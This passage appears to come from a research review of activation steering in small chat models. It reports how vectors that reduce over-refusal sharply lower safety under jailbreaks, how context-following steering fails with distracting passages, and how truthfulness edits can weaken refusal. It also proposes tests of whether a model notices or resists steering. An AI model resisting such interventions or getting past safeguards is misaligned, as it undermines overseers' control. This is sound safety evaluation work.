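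Their main case is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods on four chat models with two to eight billion parameters, and chose the settings that most increased answers to harmless requests without increasing answers to harmful ones. To test robustness, they added 25 known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) to the start of 100 harmful requests. The table shows percentages before and after steering with a difference of averages. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognize harmful content, produced the safety scores.

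| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The last column shows large losses in every model, but an operator who looked only at the first two columns of scores would probably approve most of these vectors. The other methods had the same problem, and within each model, those that reduced refusals more tended to lose more safety under jailbreaks. General abilities mostly held up, although the tests were too small to rule out modest losses. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 500 general knowledge questions fell by 7 points, which the researchers did not count as significant.

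They explain the losses with a plot of activations from Qwen2.5-7B, in which harmful requests with a jailbreak lie close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer in that region would affect both kinds of request. The explanation is plausible, but the plot reduces each activation from several thousand numbers to two, so requests that look close together may be far apart in dimensions the plot doesn't show.

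In the second case, Goyal and Daumé steered the same models to follow a supplied passage that gave a different answer in place of the right one. They then asked questions without a passage, and with a distractor, a passage on a related topic that didn't contain the answer. For the question about Australia's capital, a distractor might name Wellington as the capital of New Zealand. The first column of scores below shows agreement with the substituted answer, and the others show the percentage of right answers.

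| Model | Replaced answer | No passage | Distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

The steered models followed passages better and still answered from memory when there was no passage. With a distracting passage, three of them almost never gave the right answer. Hagström and colleagues had seen the same weakness when they switched off attention heads to favor the passage, so the weakness isn't limited to added vectors. This problem matters when steering is combined with a search engine, because searches often return related pages that don't answer the question.

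### Truthfulness and refusal

An intervention against hallucination can also weaken a model's safety training. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that greater factual accuracy often came with weaker refusal of harmful requests. They attribute this to some components carrying information about both hallucination and refusal, so that editing them to make the model more truthful also affects refusal.

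Part of the evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues comes from training rather than steering. They identified the attention heads that contributed most to false statements, then trained the model for truthfulness with LoRA, a small addition to its weights. The training reduced the influence of those heads and strengthened others that supported true answers. ITI also acts on attention heads that it selects for truthfulness, so it could plausibly have the same side effect on refusals, but the LoRA result doesn't establish that. To detect the effect, an operator has to count refusals of harmful requests before and after the intervention, because a TruthfulQA score would not reveal it.

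Steering may also have side effects beyond refusal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that it can cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change to a model leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated topics.

### Model size and family

The reliability tests cover a narrow range of models, as the table shows.

| Study | Model families | Parameters | What it scores |
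|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2, Qwen 1.5 | 7 and 14 billion | Choice between two options |
| Braun and colleagues | Llama 2 | 7 billion | Choice between two options |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 | 3 to 14 billion | Choice between two options |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 | 4 to 12 billion | Written reasoning |
| Goyal and Daumé | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 | 2 to 8 billion | Written answers |

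The best evidence that larger models are easier to steer comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose vectors worked reliably on Gemma 3 12B and had almost no effect on Gemma 3 4B. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is between them in size but belongs to another family, responded only on some GPQA questions. With one clear success among three models, the apparent link to size could easily be a coincidence.

In other tests, larger models did no better or did worse. Tan and colleagues found that vectors for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen transferred less well to changed prompts than those for the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Neither the fixed directions in AxBench nor the features for unknown names worked noticeably better in the larger Gemma 2 model. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, the largest model had the biggest loss of safety under jailbreaks, though the losses did not rise steadily with size.

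Activation capping reduced harmful responses in models with up to 70 billion parameters, so large models can be steered in at least some ways. That result doesn't show how often a steering vector moves individual inputs the wrong way at that size, and neither do Anthropic's 2025 experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which examined single prompts. A fair test of the effect of size would use several models from one family, trained with the same recipe, and tune the steering equally carefully for each.

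The tests in the table also don't show whether a model can notice steering or counteract it. A weak effect isn't evidence of resistance, because the vector may be a poor one. To test for noticing, a researcher could ask the model, with and without steering, whether something had altered its processing, and count false alarms. To test for resistance, the researcher could keep adding the same vector throughout an answer and check whether the model later corrects itself more than it does with random vectors.

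### Better data, gates and constrained edits

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering works robustly across concepts, models and tasks. As evidence, they cite three papers by researchers who developed the interventions they tested. They also argue that a behaviour need not correspond exactly to a straight line, as long as adding a vector has predictable effects. They rate steering well on specificity, but a good rating means that published work commonly shows the property under standard settings. Goyal and Daumé also found few problems under standard settings, so the disagreement is mostly about which tests should count.

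Several teams have tested whether better training examples would fix the problems critics report with steering vectors, with little success. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but none clearly steered better than the rest. Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests with refusals to the training examples so that the vector would preserve refusal. When they computed the vector as a difference of averages, safety under jailbreaks still fell by 28 points in Llama-3.1-8B, the same as without the extra examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, it fell by 15 points with the extra examples and 9 without them.

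These tests varied the format of the examples or added new ones, so a better choice of questions might still help. The signal-to-noise ratio is an easy way to compare candidate sets. But Bhattarai and Alhanai measured only a correlation, and they acknowledge that something else could cause both good separation and good steering.

A gate could help more with variation between inputs. In the opening example, suppose a gate blocked steering on 80% of the 33 questions that move the wrong way and on 10% of the other 67. The average change would rise only from 0.81 to 0.86, but the number of questions moving the wrong way would fall from 33 to about 7. The gate would have to tell the two groups apart, which is harder than recognizing a question's topic. Conditional steering still lowered mathematics accuracy sharply in the comparison by Luo and colleagues, who had not designed the gate and chose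 settings only for their effect on the target. Jailbreaks may be a harder problem for gates. If a disguised harmful request has activations like those of a harmless one, a gate that reads those activations may fail on the same request as the vector.

The third reply is to constrain the edit itself. Goyal and Daumé tested partial orthogonalization, which other researchers had developed to reduce over-refusal. It finds one direction $w_f$ for refusing harmless requests and another, $w_t$, for refusing harmful ones. With $w_t$ scaled to length 1, the idea is to compute

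$$w = w_f - \lambda\,(w_t \cdot w_f)\,w_t$$

and remove $w$ from the model's activations. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls how much of the shared part to leave out. If $w_f$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $w_t$ is (1, 0), then $\lambda = 1$ gives (0, 0.6), and the edit no longer touches the direction for refusing harmful requests.

In this independent test, the method did somewhat better than a difference of averages. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 9 to 25 points with the method and by 15 to 28 points with the difference of averages. In Gemma 2 2B, part of the advantage may come from a milder intervention, because the method also increased answers to harmless requests by less (9 points instead of 18). It gave almost no protection against distracting passages, where accuracy still fell by 10 to 22 points.

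Huang suggests limiting side effects with edits that depend on the current activation, or with vectors restricted to selected directions. He adds that a fixed vector still does not respond to the input after it is restricted. It could therefore protect another behaviour while still steering the model the wrong way on some questions. Mahmoud and colleagues also use orthogonalization, to separate changes for truthfulness from refusal. They report that it preserved refusal on two benchmarks of harmful requests and performance on ordinary tasks, but they were testing their own method.

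An operator could also include jailbreaks when choosing the vector or its strength. Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new attacks, so the final test should use kinds of jailbreak that weren't used for tuning.
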